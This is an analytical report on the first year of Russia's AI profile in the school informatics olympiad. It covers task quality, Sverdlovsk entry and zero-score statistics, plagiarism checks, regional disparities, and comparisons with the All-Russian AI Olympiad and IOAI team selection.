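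The two rules can give different answers. The first row is 103, 102, 103, 99 and 689. Its median is 103, so only the last value stands out. The faulty value raises the mean to 219, which differs from all five values by more than 50. Across the whole file, the median rule shows the most failures for the fifth logger, with four. If students take "the mean" as the mean of each row, the third and fourth loggers tie for the most failures and the fifth has fewer. The statement also gives the file's length as 50 rows in one place and 200 in another. Students could ask the jury for clarification, but the mistakes show that regional setters were rushed in the first year.

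### The "convolution filter"

The first task in the Sverdlovsk paper, "Convolution filter", gives a 3×2 matrix A of data, a 2×3 matrix B of features and a 3×3 matrix F, described as a convolution filter. Students have to calculate (A · B) · F. The paper also explains that each entry in a matrix product comes from multiplying the numbers in a row of the first matrix by the matching numbers in a column of the second and adding the results.

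This is ordinary matrix multiplication, done twice. It involves no convolution, even though the introduction to the task mentions the convolution of images.

In a real convolution, the filter is a small window that moves across an image. At each position the program multiplies every number in the filter by the number beneath it, adds up the products and writes down one result. Suppose an image is dark on the left and bright on the right, and a 2×2 filter has −1 in its left column and 1 in its right:

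| Image | Filter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 9 9 | −1 1 | 0 18 0 |
| 0 0 9 9 | −1 1 | 0 18 0 |
| 0 0 9 9 | | |

The positive and negative products cancel out where the image is uniform, so the result is 0. A result of 18 marks a vertical edge, where dark meets bright. Neural networks for images use many such filters and learn the numbers in them during training.

Matrix multiplication and convolution differ even in the size of the answer. In the Sverdlovsk task, the product A · B and the filter are both 3×3 tables. Multiplying them gives nine numbers, but convolving them without padding around the edge gives only one, because the filter fits over the table in a single position. For example, if the table has rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, and the filter has ones on the main diagonal and zeros elsewhere, multiplication leaves the table unchanged, while convolution gives 1 + 5 + 9 = 15.

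The task gives the formula explicitly, so a student who knew about convolution could still find the expected answer. But the task may mislead other students into believing that this is what a convolution filter does. Moscow's municipal paper also has a task on matrix multiplication, about the largest possible sum of the diagonal entries. It is presented simply as mathematics, which seems the better choice.

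The terminology is less of a problem in another question in the Sverdlovsk paper, because students can solve it without knowing what the terms mean. They count the possible six-layer networks built from convolutional, fully connected and normalisation layers, with no two adjacent layers of the same kind and at least one convolutional and one normalisation layer. There are 96 sequences in which adjacent layers differ, and four of these lack a required layer, which leaves 92.

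Students build a model only in the last task. They receive weather records with humidity, wind speed, cloud cover and temperature, and must predict the temperature under two new sets of conditions. They could do this in a spreadsheet by fitting a linear formula. Two reasonable models would give slightly different temperatures, but the task statement specifies neither a method nor a permitted error, so students could not tell how precise their answers had to be.

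### One idea at different ages

Several papers include a group of models that vote, a technique used in machine learning. Models often make different mistakes, so their combined answer can be better than any single model's. The setters adapted this idea for students of very different ages.

The paper for grades 4 and 5 in the 2026 invitational round includes a problem in which three models answer "yes" or "no" to 40 questions and a fourth always gives their majority answer. The fourth model answers "yes" to 15 questions, and all four models agree on 12 of these. Students have to find how many questions received exactly one "no". The answer is 3, because exactly one model answered "no" to each of the remaining 15 − 12 = 3 questions. Questions with a majority "no" don't count, because at least two of the first three models and the fourth answered "no" to them.

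In Moscow's school-stage paper for grades 9 to 11, three models classify 100 photographs as cats or dogs, with their votes weighted 2, 1 and 3. Students add up the weighted votes in a spreadsheet, apply a threshold and find that the combined vote is correct for 69 photographs. In Sverdlovsk's municipal paper, students calculate the probability that at least two of three voting models predict class 1. The models are independent and each predicts class 1 with probability 0.7, so the answer is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784.

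The invitational papers also cover model evaluation in increasing depth. In the paper for grades 4 and 5, a model is used to detect cats in 20 photographs. It flags two of the six photographs that contain cats and none of the other 14. Students calculate an accuracy of 16/20, or 0.8, and a recall of 2/6, or 0.33, which shows that a model with 80 per cent accuracy can still miss most of the cats.

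*Задания пригласительного этапа ВсОШ по информатике (профиль «Искусственный интеллект») для 6-7 классов* (2026) ("Tasks of the invitational round for grades 6 and 7") gives students a model's accuracy (80 per cent) and recall (40 per cent) on 20 photographs, but only half of its answers. Students have to work backwards from these figures. At 80 per cent accuracy, the model made four mistakes. Recall of 40 per cent requires the number of cats to be a multiple of five, and with ten cats the model would have missed six, so there must be five. It found two and missed three, and its fourth mistake was reporting a cat where there was none. Students put these numbers into a confusion matrix, a table that compares a model's answers with the truth.

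Younger students mostly solve these problems on paper. For its May 2026 practice contest, the Talent and Success foundation required a spreadsheet editor and a programming environment only from grade 6. The youngest group had 90 minutes and the two older groups had 120. According to the Vologda rules, the municipal stage included short-answer tasks in grades 7 and 8 because few students of that age can program at the start of the school year. From grade 9 on, Vologda set only programming tasks.

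### How much of it is artificial intelligence?

The Sverdlovsk memo for participants lists four topics for the municipal contest: mathematics, programming, data analysis and machine learning. Students there had 180 minutes for seven tasks and could make up to 20 submissions. The four topics also fit the other papers well, so the table below uses them as headings. Machine learning includes building a model, choosing its error measure and judging its results. A task that mentions a neural network but requires only algebra counts as mathematics.

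| Paper | Mathematics | Programming | Data analysis | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitational, grades 4–5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Moscow school stage, grades 9–11 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Moscow municipal stage, grades 9–11 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sverdlovsk municipal stage, grades 9–11 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Regional stage, first round | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Regional stage, second round | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

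Some tasks could reasonably go in another column. Task H of the first regional round, for example, counts as machine learning here but is also a programming task. Even so, machine learning dominates only in the second regional round. It accounts for 12 of the 112 points at Moscow's school stage, 100 of the 600 at its municipal stage and 100 of the 400 in the first regional round.

There is a good case for this order, since mathematics and programming are the foundations of the field and schools everywhere teach them. If the first papers had tested knowledge of particular models, they would have excluded many able students whose schools had no course in artificial intelligence. Papers that explain their terms, as the lemur task does, give those students a fair chance.

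The format disadvantages students who have taught themselves machine learning but have little experience of mathematical competitions. Pasechnik described finding self-taught students as a purpose of the olympiad, but a student who could clean the rental data and train a good model might never reach that task. In the first regional round, 300 of the 400 points came from mathematics, with almost no credit for partial answers. Experienced mathematics competitors, by contrast, could get through the school and municipal stages with hardly any machine learning, then face three tasks on it in a single round.

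## Two regions in the first year: Sverdlovsk and St Petersburg

Sverdlovsk Region, in the Urals, has about 4.2 million people in 73 municipalities, and its capital is Yekaterinburg. The region has published detailed figures on the first year of the four profiles. According to the digest that the Golden Section foundation compiled for the region, entries in informatics at the school stage rose by 43 per cent, from 22,494 to 32,079. At the municipal stage, the share of students who scored zero fell from 50 to 12 per cent.

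The foundation says the division into profiles attracted more students and suggests that it may also explain the fall in zero scores. Both explanations are partly right, but the figures do not show that the region suddenly had many more capable students. The figures also combine all the informatics profiles, so the number of students who chose artificial intelligence is unknown.

### Entries at the school stage

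The school stage ran online on the Talent and Success foundation's platform in informatics and five other subjects. Total entries across the six subjects rose by 15 per cent, and informatics grew fastest.

| Subject | 2024/25 | 2025/26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informatics | 22,494 | 32,079 | +43% |
| Astronomy | 8,441 | 10,776 | +28% |
| Physics | 21,077 | 24,698 | +17% |
| Biology | 46,743 | 52,579 | +12% |
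| Mathematics | 140,785 | 156,744 | +11% |
| Chemistry | 17,899 | 19,716 | +10% |

The other five subjects grew by 12.6 per cent. At that rate informatics would have reached about 25,300 entries, so general growth does not explain the remaining 6,750 or so. A year earlier, informatics had grown more slowly than the other five, by 20 per cent compared with 30. The change came in the year of the split, which is fairly good evidence that the split contributed to the extra entries.

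Some of the extra entries in informatics must have come from technology, which lost robotics and information security to it, but these transfers cannot account for the whole increase. Technology's own entries also rose, from 21,944 to 26,634. The two subjects' combined entries, which are unaffected by movement between them, grew by 32 per cent, while entries in the other 22 subjects grew by 6 per cent.

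Double counting is harder to rule out. A student who entered two informatics profiles may appear twice in the foundation's totals. If a little over a quarter of the students had entered a second profile, that would account for all 6,750 unexplained entries.

These totals can depend heavily on the rules, as they already had in technology. In 2023/24, Sverdlovsk had 32,675 technology entries. Students could enter several profiles, and the school stage had no practical round. The next year, the region limited each student to one profile and made the practical round compulsory in most profiles, and entries fell by a third (Golden Section foundation, 2025). Both changes were made at the same time, so their separate effects are unclear.

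Sverdlovsk probably applied the same limit to informatics in 2025/26. It had just applied the limit to technology, and the Ministry's letter of September 2025 probably required it. If schools followed the limit, few students were counted twice.

The Engineering Lyceum of Novosibirsk State Technical University, which is outside both regions, gives some indication of how students chose between profiles. It published its school-stage results separately for each profile, and no student appears on more than one list.

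| Profile | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 81 | 55% |
| Information security | 30 | 21% |
| Robotics | 23 | 16% |
| Artificial intelligence | 12 | 8% |

Artificial intelligence was the least popular of the four profiles, and nobody below grade 7 entered it. Three of the four eleventh-graders scored between 70 and 100 points out of 112, while the best of the three students in grades 9 and 10 scored 32. One engineering school is a poor sample of Novosibirsk and a worse one of Sverdlovsk. But if Sverdlovsk's students had chosen profiles in the same proportions, programming would have had about 17,800 entries, fewer than the whole contest had the year before, when it wasn't divided into profiles. The new profiles would then have drawn students away from the old contest as well as bringing in new ones.

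School-stage entries are a weak measure of interest. In its 2024/25 digest, the foundation suspected that some schools made students take part regardless of their interest or preparation. In the foundation's 2025/26 ranking of municipalities, 94.6 per cent of Yekaterinburg's students in grades 4 to 11 entered at least one subject. In Uralsky, a small closed town, all 145 did, and none reached the regional stage.

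### Zero scores at the municipal stage

At the municipal stage, the number of informatics students fell by 17 per cent, despite the subject's growth elsewhere and the addition of two contests from technology.

| Stage | Informatics, 2024/25 | Informatics, 2025/26 | Technology, 2024/25 | Technology, 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | 22,494 | 32,079 | 21,944 | 26,634 |
| Municipal | 3,035 | 2,515 | 2,780 | 2,421 |
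| Regional | 208 | 266 | 143 | 96 |
| Final | 19 | 38 | 5 | 1 |

In 2024/25 there were 13 or 14 municipal entrants in informatics for every 100 at the school stage, and a year later there were eight. The drop matters because the foundation had blamed the earlier zero scores on passing scores that were too low. Those passing scores, which the Talent and Success foundation had recommended, let through many students who were not ready for harder tasks.

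Stricter selection would reduce the share of zeros, but by much less than the actual fall. In 2024/25, 1,515 students scored zero. If the organisers had kept out 520 of them and changed nothing else, 995 of the remaining 2,515 students, or 40 per cent, would still have scored zero. The actual share was 12 per cent, about 300 students. The number who scored at least one point also rose, from about 1,520 to 2,210, and excluding weak students would not by itself increase that number.

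The tasks are a more likely cause. Before the split, everyone had to write programs, and a beginner who could not get one to work might score zero. The other profiles have different formats. Most students get a few points on a theory paper with many short questions, and the Sverdlovsk artificial intelligence paper opened with a matrix calculation and explained how to do it.

The overall share of zeros could therefore fall without any programmer doing better. To take an extreme case, suppose only 500 students entered programming and half of them scored zero, as in the year before. If 50 of the other 2,015 students also scored zero, 300 students, or 12 per cent, would have zeros.

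Mathematics provides a useful comparison because it was not split:

| Share of zero scores | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| School stage, informatics | 34% | 23% |
| School stage, mathematics | 34% | 22% |
| Municipal stage, informatics | 50% | 12% |
| Municipal stage, mathematics | 69% | 59% |

At the school stage the two subjects improved almost equally, and easier papers on the shared platform would be enough to explain this without the profiles. At the municipal stage the fall in informatics was almost four times as large as in mathematics. The split into profiles probably contributed to this difference, mainly by giving students different tasks. Zero scores for each profile would show whether it did.

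At the regional stage, most of the growth in informatics seems to have come from entrants switching from technology. Informatics gained 58 entrants and technology lost 47, so their combined total rose only from 351 to 362.

### Checks for copied and generated code

An automatic system marks most informatics tasks, so local jurors have little room to mark generously. In biology, regional experts rechecked 107 municipal papers and found marks too high in 55 per cent of them. The greater risk in informatics is that a student submits a program written by somebody else or by an AI service.

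The rules forbid both, including in the artificial intelligence profile, where students may train their own model but may not ask a chatbot to write the program. During the municipal round, students could open only the contest system and an online compiler. Members of the regional subject committee checked all submitted work.

For programming, they used MOSS (Measure of Software Similarity), a service hosted at Stanford. Such programs ignore easily disguised features such as spacing and variable names, break the rest of the code into short overlapping pieces, and look for pieces that two solutions share. A copied program will therefore still produce a close match even if the student renames every variable. The committee then examined every entry with 150 points or more.

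For artificial intelligence, the committee used a similar tool built into Yandex Contest, which hosted the round. The committee then examined all entries with at least 400 points. It also looked at students who had made many submissions without scoring or had repeatedly run their programs on the sample tests.

The committee interprets similar programs differently depending on where they come from. Within one school they suggest copying, which is a less likely explanation when the students live in distant towns. The foundation says that matches between distant towns often mean the students used the same AI service, because such services produce a limited number of solutions to a given task and can give nearly identical code to students who have never met.

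Similar code also has innocent explanations. Students who know the fast solution to the task about the warmest run of days will write almost the same few lines. So will students who learned a standard algorithm from the same online course, and Sverdlovsk teaches informatics online to students across the region.

Coincidences also become likely when a tool compares every student with every other. A contest with 1,000 students has 499,500 pairs. Even if only one innocent pair in 100,000 looked suspicious, the tool would wrongly flag about five pairs, or up to ten students.

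The tools can also miss cheating. A student can ask a chatbot for an unusual solution or rewrite its answer enough to avoid a match. Many tasks in the artificial intelligence profile require only a number, and matching correct answers to these tasks don't prove that students cheated.

The history of a student's submissions is often better evidence. Someone who works alone usually leaves a record of errors and corrections. A polished program submitted at the first attempt, in a style unlike the student's other solutions, is more suspicious. In 2024/25 the committee read the successful and failed submissions of 938 students. Asking students to explain their code would also help, although a nervous 14-year-old might do this badly even if the work was honest.

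The committee disqualified 25 students in programming and 12 in artificial intelligence. The rates of cheating in the two contests cannot be compared because the number of students in each is unknown. A year earlier, when informatics was one contest, the committee had disqualified 93 students. The number may have fallen because fewer students cheated, because generated code had become harder to recognise, or because fewer students wrote programs.

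According to the region's memo for participants, if two solutions match, both students lose all their points, regardless of who submitted first. This discourages students from sharing their work, but it also punishes a student whose neighbour copied from their screen without permission.

The school stage caused more open conflict. The platform's operator annulled some students' results in informatics, and parents complained to the region's education ministry. The Golden Section foundation blames the complaints on formulaic replies to the students' appeals. It does not say how many results were annulled or why, though suspected cheating is the most likely reason. The region recorded four appeals in informatics at this stage, and all four failed.

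The platform's operator also published the technical requirements for informatics less than a week before the contest, and schools sometimes waited six days or more for answers to their questions. Results came late, which delayed the appeals and the passing scores for the municipal stage and left students less time to prepare.

The regional stage, which students take in person under supervision, had fewer such disputes. Organisers removed or disqualified seven students across all subjects, mostly for using phones or outside help, but none in informatics.

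### Preparation for the final

Between February and April 2026, the Golden Section foundation ran 27 short training courses for students who were going to a final. In informatics, it ran separate courses in programming, robotics and information security. The programming course lasted 70 hours and was among the longest in any subject. Some students who had narrowly missed the final could also attend informatics courses.

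There was no course in artificial intelligence. The foundation explains that the profile was new, so it had no experience of teaching the subject, no past tasks and no teaching materials. Finalists could instead consult members of the regional jury.

The explanation is reasonable, but some material already existed, and a teacher may have been harder to find than tasks. The region had its own municipal paper, and its jury had just worked with both papers from the regional stage. A few days spent on the flat-price task and similar data would have been useful preparation.

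The region offered much more support for programming. The Golden Section foundation (2024) planned classes for 2024/25 under Vladimir Cherepanov, a two-time winner of the national olympiad in informatics. One in-person programme in Yekaterinburg provided 84 hours of teaching between September and December. There was also a camp before the final and another in summer. A student who chose artificial intelligence a year later gave up much of this support.

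Even in programming, access depended on where students lived. Children in Yekaterinburg could attend classes in person from grade 3, while those in other municipalities studied online from grade 6.

### Yekaterinburg and the rest of the region

The difference between Yekaterinburg and the rest of the region grows sharply once students have to qualify by their scores. These figures cover all 24 subjects in 2025/26. The first three rows count students, and the others count participations or awards.

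| | Yekaterinburg | Whole region | Yekaterinburg's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in grades 4–11 | 148,215 | 384,315 | 39% |
| School stage | 140,160 | 296,258 | 47% |
| Municipal stage | 29,112 | 65,428 | 44% |
| Regional stage | 1,734 | 2,863 | 61% |
| Final | 123 | 141 | 87% |
| Awards at the final | 57 | 63 | 90% |

Two schools account for most of this lead at the final. SUNC, the specialised school of Ural Federal University, had 60 participations, and Gymnasium No. 9 had 25. Together they won 42 of the region's 63 awards.

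Participation in informatics is concentrated in the same way. Thirteen municipalities had no participants in the municipal stage, and students from only 17 reached the regional stage. The number was also 17 the year before, when there was one contest instead of four, so the new profiles brought more students to the regional stage but did not increase the number of municipalities represented.

Small places can do well at getting students to the regional stage. Verkhneye Dubrovo had 11 entries from 109 students in grades 9 to 11, a higher rate than Yekaterinburg's. Beryozovsky, a town next to Yekaterinburg, had only 17 entries from 1,977 students. Distance from Yekaterinburg therefore only partly explains the differences, and the foundation also cites municipalities that do little to prepare students.

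Still, distance causes practical problems. Some students from remote areas leave the regional rounds early to catch transport home, as the adults accompanying them tell them to. The remote districts of Garinsky and Taborinsky had 14 invitations to the regional stage between them, but nobody arranged for the students to attend.

Across the region, almost 16 per cent of those invited to the regional stage did not come, the highest share in four years. In informatics the figure was about 12 per cent, or 36 of 302 students. The reasons across all subjects included illness, weather, lack of money and clashes with other contests.

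### The finalists and transfers to Moscow

Sverdlovsk received 39 invitations to the informatics final in 2026, compared with 19 the year before. Of the 39 students, 37 had reached the passing score and two had won awards at the previous final. Thirty-eight took part, more than the region sent in any other subject. Two became winners and 16 prize-winners, so 47 per cent received an award, up from 37 per cent in 2025.

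The team doubled, but the final had more than tripled in size since 2022/23. If the 2025 final was close to that larger size, Sverdlovsk's share fell from more than 5 per cent to about 3 per cent. The larger team therefore does not show that the region became stronger relative to others.

The 18 awards may include several in artificial intelligence or none. Four of the region's eight mathematics finalists also competed in informatics, and three of those four won informatics awards. Three other informatics finalists were in grades 6 to 8 and competed on the tasks for older students.

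Sverdlovsk lost some of its finalists when they transferred to schools in Moscow and Moscow Region. A student who moves after the regional stage keeps their place in the final, and the new region counts any award as its own.

Award-holders were moving elsewhere before the artificial intelligence profile existed. Organisers from 79 regions met in Yekaterinburg in October 2024, and a panel there discussed the problem. One proposal was for the federal government to top up prizes in poorer regions to match the largest regional prize. Another was to copy regions that pay grants to successful students who stay for university. These proposals suggest that money is one reason for the moves, although better teaching and easier access to Moscow's universities may also matter.

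Such transfers also make it harder to judge a region's teaching by its results at the final, and they may reduce the region's incentive to pay for training.

### ITMO's regional round in St Petersburg

ITMO University hosted 685 students at the regional stage in informatics in 2026, according to ITMO.NEWS. That total, like Sverdlovsk's, covers all four profiles. It is more than two and a half times as large as Sverdlovsk's, although St Petersburg has only about a third more people. Strong specialist schools probably explain part of the difference. But each region sets its own passing score for this stage, so St Petersburg may also have admitted students whom Sverdlovsk would have turned away.

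The contrast is clearer in preparation for artificial intelligence. ITMO offers school students special classes and summer and winter schools, and lists artificial intelligence separately from informatics among its olympiad subjects. The teachers are university lecturers and former award-holders who now study there. The university's information security faculty also held a two-day camp for the informatics contest, with lessons on data structures and dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by combining the answers to smaller ones.

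Sverdlovsk has a strong university too, and SUNC's results show how much a university school can achieve, but ITMO was also directly involved in the new contest. Andrey Stankevich and Artur Ignatiev supervised the preparation of the tasks for all four profiles. ITMO's team for cybersecurity competitions also wrote practical tasks and built a platform for the municipal stage.

This expertise gives students in St Petersburg an advantage even if everyone keeps the tasks secret, and there is no sign that anyone leaked them. Teachers who work near the setters are likely to know which topics the setters consider important and what a good solution looks like. A teacher in a small town in the Urals has to work this out from the first published papers.

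The meeting in Yekaterinburg had already discussed such conflicts of interest. One proposal was that jurors at the municipal, regional and final stages should tell the organisers if they also train contestants. This rule would be useful in artificial intelligence, where few people can yet do either job, but it would not give other regions any teachers. Recordings of ITMO's classes or a set of its practice tasks would help those regions more.

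## The older All-Russian AI Olympiad and the route to the international contest

Russia has two national artificial intelligence contests for school students, and their names are easy to confuse. The All-Russian AI Olympiad (*Всероссийская олимпиада по искусственному интеллекту*) has run every year since 2021, with its own rounds and awards. The AI profile is part of the informatics contest of the national olympiad (*Всероссийская олимпиада школьников*). The Ministry of Education organises both. The National Technology Olympiad, a separate engineering contest, also has a profile called "artificial intelligence".

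Russia selects its team for the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) through yet another process. In 2026 the AI Alliance, an association of technology companies that includes Sber, T-Bank and VK, chose the team together with Central University, a private university in Moscow. Their published accounts give no sign that results in the AI profile counted towards selection.

### How the older contest works

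Students in grades 8 to 11 apply online in September and do not have to qualify through their school. In 2025 the qualifying round ran from 29 September to 4 October, the main round from 16 to 19 October and the final from 17 to 21 November, according to HSE University's *Registration for Russian Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence 2025 Now Open* (2025). The contest takes less than two months, while the national olympiad lasts from autumn to spring.

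Students can sit the first two rounds at home, and only the final takes place in person. In 2024 the organisers paid for travel and accommodation for the finalists and the adults who came with them, according to the Ministry of Education's brochure for that season. Both arrangements help students from remote places, such as the two Sverdlovsk districts that sent nobody to the national olympiad's regional stage.

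Companies and universities contribute heavily to the tasks. In 2025, VK, T-Bank, the classified-advertising site Avito and the online retailer RWB supplied the data. HSE University, a large research university in Moscow, has helped prepare the tasks since the first season and has members on the organising committee and the jury. Many past winners have gone on to study at HSE.

The organisers opened the contest to foreign students in 2025 and to students at Russian vocational colleges in 2026. When applications opened in September 2026, the Minister of Education, Sergey Kravtsov, said that admitting college students was a way for universities and technology companies to find strong young practitioners (Moskva news agency, 2026, *Стартовал прием заявок на Всероссийскую олимпиаду по искусственному интеллекту*). The national olympiad has no equivalent for college students.

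### The 2026 season

The sixth season drew more than 68,000 applications, and 3,540 people from 29 countries reached the main round, according to *Космические задачи и 100 баллов ЕГЭ* (2026), a report in the teachers' newspaper Uchitelskaya Gazeta. The Ministry later reported 69,000 applications. Kravtsov's figure of 67,000 probably excludes foreigners, because he was speaking of students from Russia's regions.

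| Step | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Applied | 68,000–69,000 |
| Took part in the qualifying round | More than 36,000 |
| Reached the main round | 3,540 |
| Reached the final | 60 or 61 |
| Won an award (Russian students) | 11 |

Nearly half of the applicants never attempted the qualifying tasks. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko told the finalists that fewer than one in a thousand had reached the final. That is true of applicants, but among those who attempted the qualifying tasks the figure was about one in 600.

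Another reason applications are a poor measure of interest is that in 2024 a school could become a "co-organiser" of the contest by generating many registrations and some media coverage. If the same offer stood in 2026, some schools had a reason to register whole classes. The number of participants is more reliable, and it has grown quickly, from about 15,900 in 2023 to more than 18,000 in 2024 and twice that in 2026. Foreign and college students account for some of the growth.

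College students did surprisingly well in the qualifying round. They submitted over 6,600 applications and took 593 places in the main round, or about nine for every 100 applications. School students took 2,947 places, fewer than five for every 100 applications. Perhaps a larger share of the college applicants took part, or the organisers set a lower passing score for them.

The reports differ by one on the number of finalists. Mona Platonova (2026), in *Стартовал финальный этап олимпиады по искусственному интеллекту*, counted 51 Russian and 10 foreign students at the opening. The Ministry counted 60 in total in its announcement of the results, which the Moskva news agency (2026) quoted in *Двое школьников из Москвы стали призерами Всероссийской олимпиады по ИИ*. The Ministry also counted 14 finalists from Moscow, while the city's education department counted 15, so a single Moscow student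 may explain the difference.

The Russian finalists came from 18 regions, so about four in five regions had no finalist. Moscow, St Petersburg, Moscow Region and Tatarstan had 30 finalists in total. Moscow and Moscow Region accounted for a little over a third of the Russian finalists, compared with 53 per cent of participations in the national olympiad finals. The older contest therefore looks less dominated by the capital, although this compares about 50 students in one field with an olympiad in 24 subjects.

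The three Russian winners came from Penza Region, St Petersburg and Ivanovo Region, and the student from Penza Region had the best result overall. The eight prize-winners came from Moscow, St Petersburg, Tatarstan, Belgorod Region and Novosibirsk Region. St Petersburg's six finalists won three awards, while Moscow's 14 or 15 won two. Only two finalists were girls, and one of them won a prize.

One of Moscow's two awards may belong to a student who moved there from Volgograd over the summer. The prize-winner, an eleventh-grader at a Moscow school, has the same name as a tenth-grader from Volgograd who won gold at the IOAI in August. If they are the same person, Moscow's results include a medallist trained in Volgograd.

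Anna Borisova (2026) reports in *Петербуржцы в числе победителей и призеров олимпиады по искусственному интеллекту* that foreign students had a separate ranking. A tenth-grader from Armenia came first, ahead of students from Belarus and Kazakhstan.

### Satellite images and distant planets

The qualifying round's six tasks included writing code, building a model that made accurate predictions and answering ten questions about a table of data, according to Uchitelskaya Gazeta's *Школьники и студенты могут присоединиться к олимпиаде по ИИ до 6 октября* (2026). In the AI profile, by contrast, a student could reach the second regional round with little or no experience of training models. The older contest therefore suits students who have taught themselves machine learning better, although its qualifying round also tested mathematics and algorithms.

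The final had two six-hour individual rounds at MEPhI, a Moscow university specialising in nuclear research. The season's theme was space. Specialists from HSE and RUDN University set the tasks using data from the state space corporation Roscosmos, according to Platonova's *У московских школьников две медали на олимпиаде по искусственному интеллекту* (2026).

In one task, finalists received satellite images of urban areas and had to predict how purchases in each area divide among 25 categories, such as groceries, transport and entertainment. The images differed in building type, road density and the amount of commercial, industrial and green space.

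This is harder than predicting rents from a table, which students did in the second regional round of the AI profile. A table already has a column for each feature of a flat, but an image is only a grid of coloured points. The model has to turn those points into useful features, such as how much of the area is road, and then make 25 related predictions instead of one. A common approach is to take a neural network already trained to recognise objects in photographs, use its internal description of each image as a row of features, and train a smaller model on those rows.

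The other task concerned the atmospheres of exoplanets, planets that orbit other stars. When such a planet passes in front of its star, its atmosphere absorbs some of the starlight. Physicists can simulate the atmosphere under chosen conditions and calculate how much light it would absorb. Students had to do the reverse and infer the conditions from the absorption profile. These included the strength of the star's X-ray and ultraviolet radiation, the ratio of helium to hydrogen, the rate at which the star loses mass, and whether the hydrogen was in atoms or molecules.

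One simulation can take up to 30 hours on a graphics processor, so trying 1,000 sets of conditions could take a single processor almost three and a half years. A model trained on finished simulations can learn the link between profile and conditions and then give an answer almost at once. Most of the answers are numbers, but the last is a choice between two categories, so a student has to combine two kinds of prediction. The task is also harder because different conditions can produce similar profiles.

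Both tasks are much harder than anything in the AI profile's regional papers, but they come from a final with about 60 contestants. A fair comparison would use the tasks from the AI profile's own final in March, which may have been much closer in difficulty.

### The two contests compared

| | AI profile | All-Russian AI Olympiad |
|---|---|---|
| First season | 2025/26 | 2021 |
| Legal status | Part of informatics in the national olympiad | Separate contest on the Science Ministry's list of school olympiads |
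| Who can enter | School students, from grade 5 at the school stage; grades 9–11 at the final | Grades 8–11, college students and foreigners |
| How they enter | Through their school, then by results at each stage | Online application |
| Rounds | Four, from autumn to spring | Three, from September to November |
| Early tasks | Mostly mathematics and programming | Programming, data analysis and a predictive model |
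| Latest final | March 2026, with about 300 contestants if the four profiles were equal in size | November 2026, with 60 or 61 |
| Share of finalists with awards | Up to 45% | About 22% of the Russian finalists |
| Main benefit | Entry to matching degree programmes without exams | 100 exam points in informatics; exam-free entry at some universities |

A student can enter both contests in the same autumn. The AI profile reaches younger students and gives many more of them a chance of an award, while the older contest has them work with real data sooner. Preparing for one should help with the other, especially with the second regional round of the AI profile.

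The difference in legal status matters most at university admission. The education law grants exam-free entry to award-holders of the national olympiad. Admission benefits for the AI Olympiad depend on a list that the Ministry of Science and Higher Education approves each year, and universities decide what they offer for each contest on it.

In its brochure for 2024, the Ministry of Education described the older contest as a candidate for that list and promised extra points at more than 50 universities. By November the contest was on the list at level II, the middle of three levels, according to www1.ru's *Winners of the All-Russian Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence will have a chance to enter universities without exams* (2024). In 2026 the ministry promised winners and prize-winners 100 points for the Unified State Exam in informatics.

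Those points usually come with a condition. Siberian Federal University's admission rules for 2026 require award-holders of listed olympiads to score at least 75 in the relevant exam and count only awards from grades 10 and 11. HSE's rules for its Nizhny Novgorod campus set the same minimum score and count an olympiad only if it was on the list in the year the student took part.

Suppose an applicant has 85 points in Russian, 80 in mathematics and 82 in informatics, a total of 247. An award from the AI Olympiad raises the informatics score to 100 and the total to 265, but the applicant still has to compete for a place. If the applicant had scored only 70 in informatics, the award would give no benefit at a university that requires a confirming score of 75. An award-holder from the national olympiad's final needs no confirming score.

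However, HSE's Moscow campus accepts the national award in artificial intelligence less widely than the one in programming. For awards from 2026 on, at least two degree programmes there distinguish between the informatics profiles. According to the university's 2026 admission rules, applied mathematics and informatics admits award-holders in programming and artificial intelligence without exams, while software engineering does so only for those in programming. Many other programmes there list "informatics" without specifying a profile, as does the new artificial intelligence faculty at Moscow State University.

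At least one leading university, HSE, does not treat the four profiles alike, so a student who hopes to study software engineering there has a good reason to stay with programming.

### How Russia chose its IOAI team

The 2026 selection contest was called Northern Eurasia OAI. Its remote stages had 164 candidates from 17 countries. After a three-day qualifying round, 60 students from 23 Russian cities went to a training camp at SberUniversity, Sber's corporate university.

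At the camp, students solved 12 problems in more than 30 hours of competition and attended 13 lectures by specialists from universities and technology companies, according to the AI Alliance's *The Russian National Team for the International AI Olympiad (IOAI 2026)* (2026). On 12 May the AI Alliance announced the eight students selected for the team. They then trained for two months on individual programmes drawn up by Central University.

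There were only 164 candidates. If the 60 students at the camp were among them, more than a third of the candidates got that far, whereas fewer than one in ten participants in the AI Olympiad's qualifying round reached even its main round. Most of the candidates had probably already proved themselves elsewhere. The AI Alliance does not explain how students became candidates, which is the only stage where a result in the AI profile could have helped them.

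The AI Alliance's *For the third consecutive year, the Russian high school team* (2026) reports that the medallists had won awards at the All-Russian AI Olympiad, the Asia-Pacific Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, the AI Challenge and "other prestigious" contests. It does not name the AI profile, though the profile could be among those other contests.

The link with the All-Russian AI Olympiad is older and better documented. At its award ceremony in November 2024, the organisers announced a course to prepare the winners for the next IOAI, with teachers from Central University and the Alliance's companies (www1.ru: *Russian schoolchildren will begin preparing for the International AI Olympiad*, 2024).

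The AI Challenge is an international contest for school and university students. By late August 2026 it had more than 10,000 entrants from 75 countries, with the largest numbers from Russia, India, Indonesia and Kazakhstan (Sergey Osipov, 2026, *Все флаги в гости. Конкурс AI Challenge заинтересовал молодёжь из 75 стран*). It finished with 16,000 entrants from 95 countries and a prize fund of 15.6 million roubles (Polina Devyatova, 2026, *Таланты со всего мира. В Москве наградили победителей AI Challenge 2026*). That season ended in November, so the IOAI medallists must have won their AI Challenge awards in earlier seasons.

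China ran the first Asia-Pacific contest online in 2026. Central University and the AI Alliance will host the next one in Russia in April 2027. Countries may use the contest as an official qualifying round for the IOAI, so it could give the two organisations another way to choose a team without the national olympiad.

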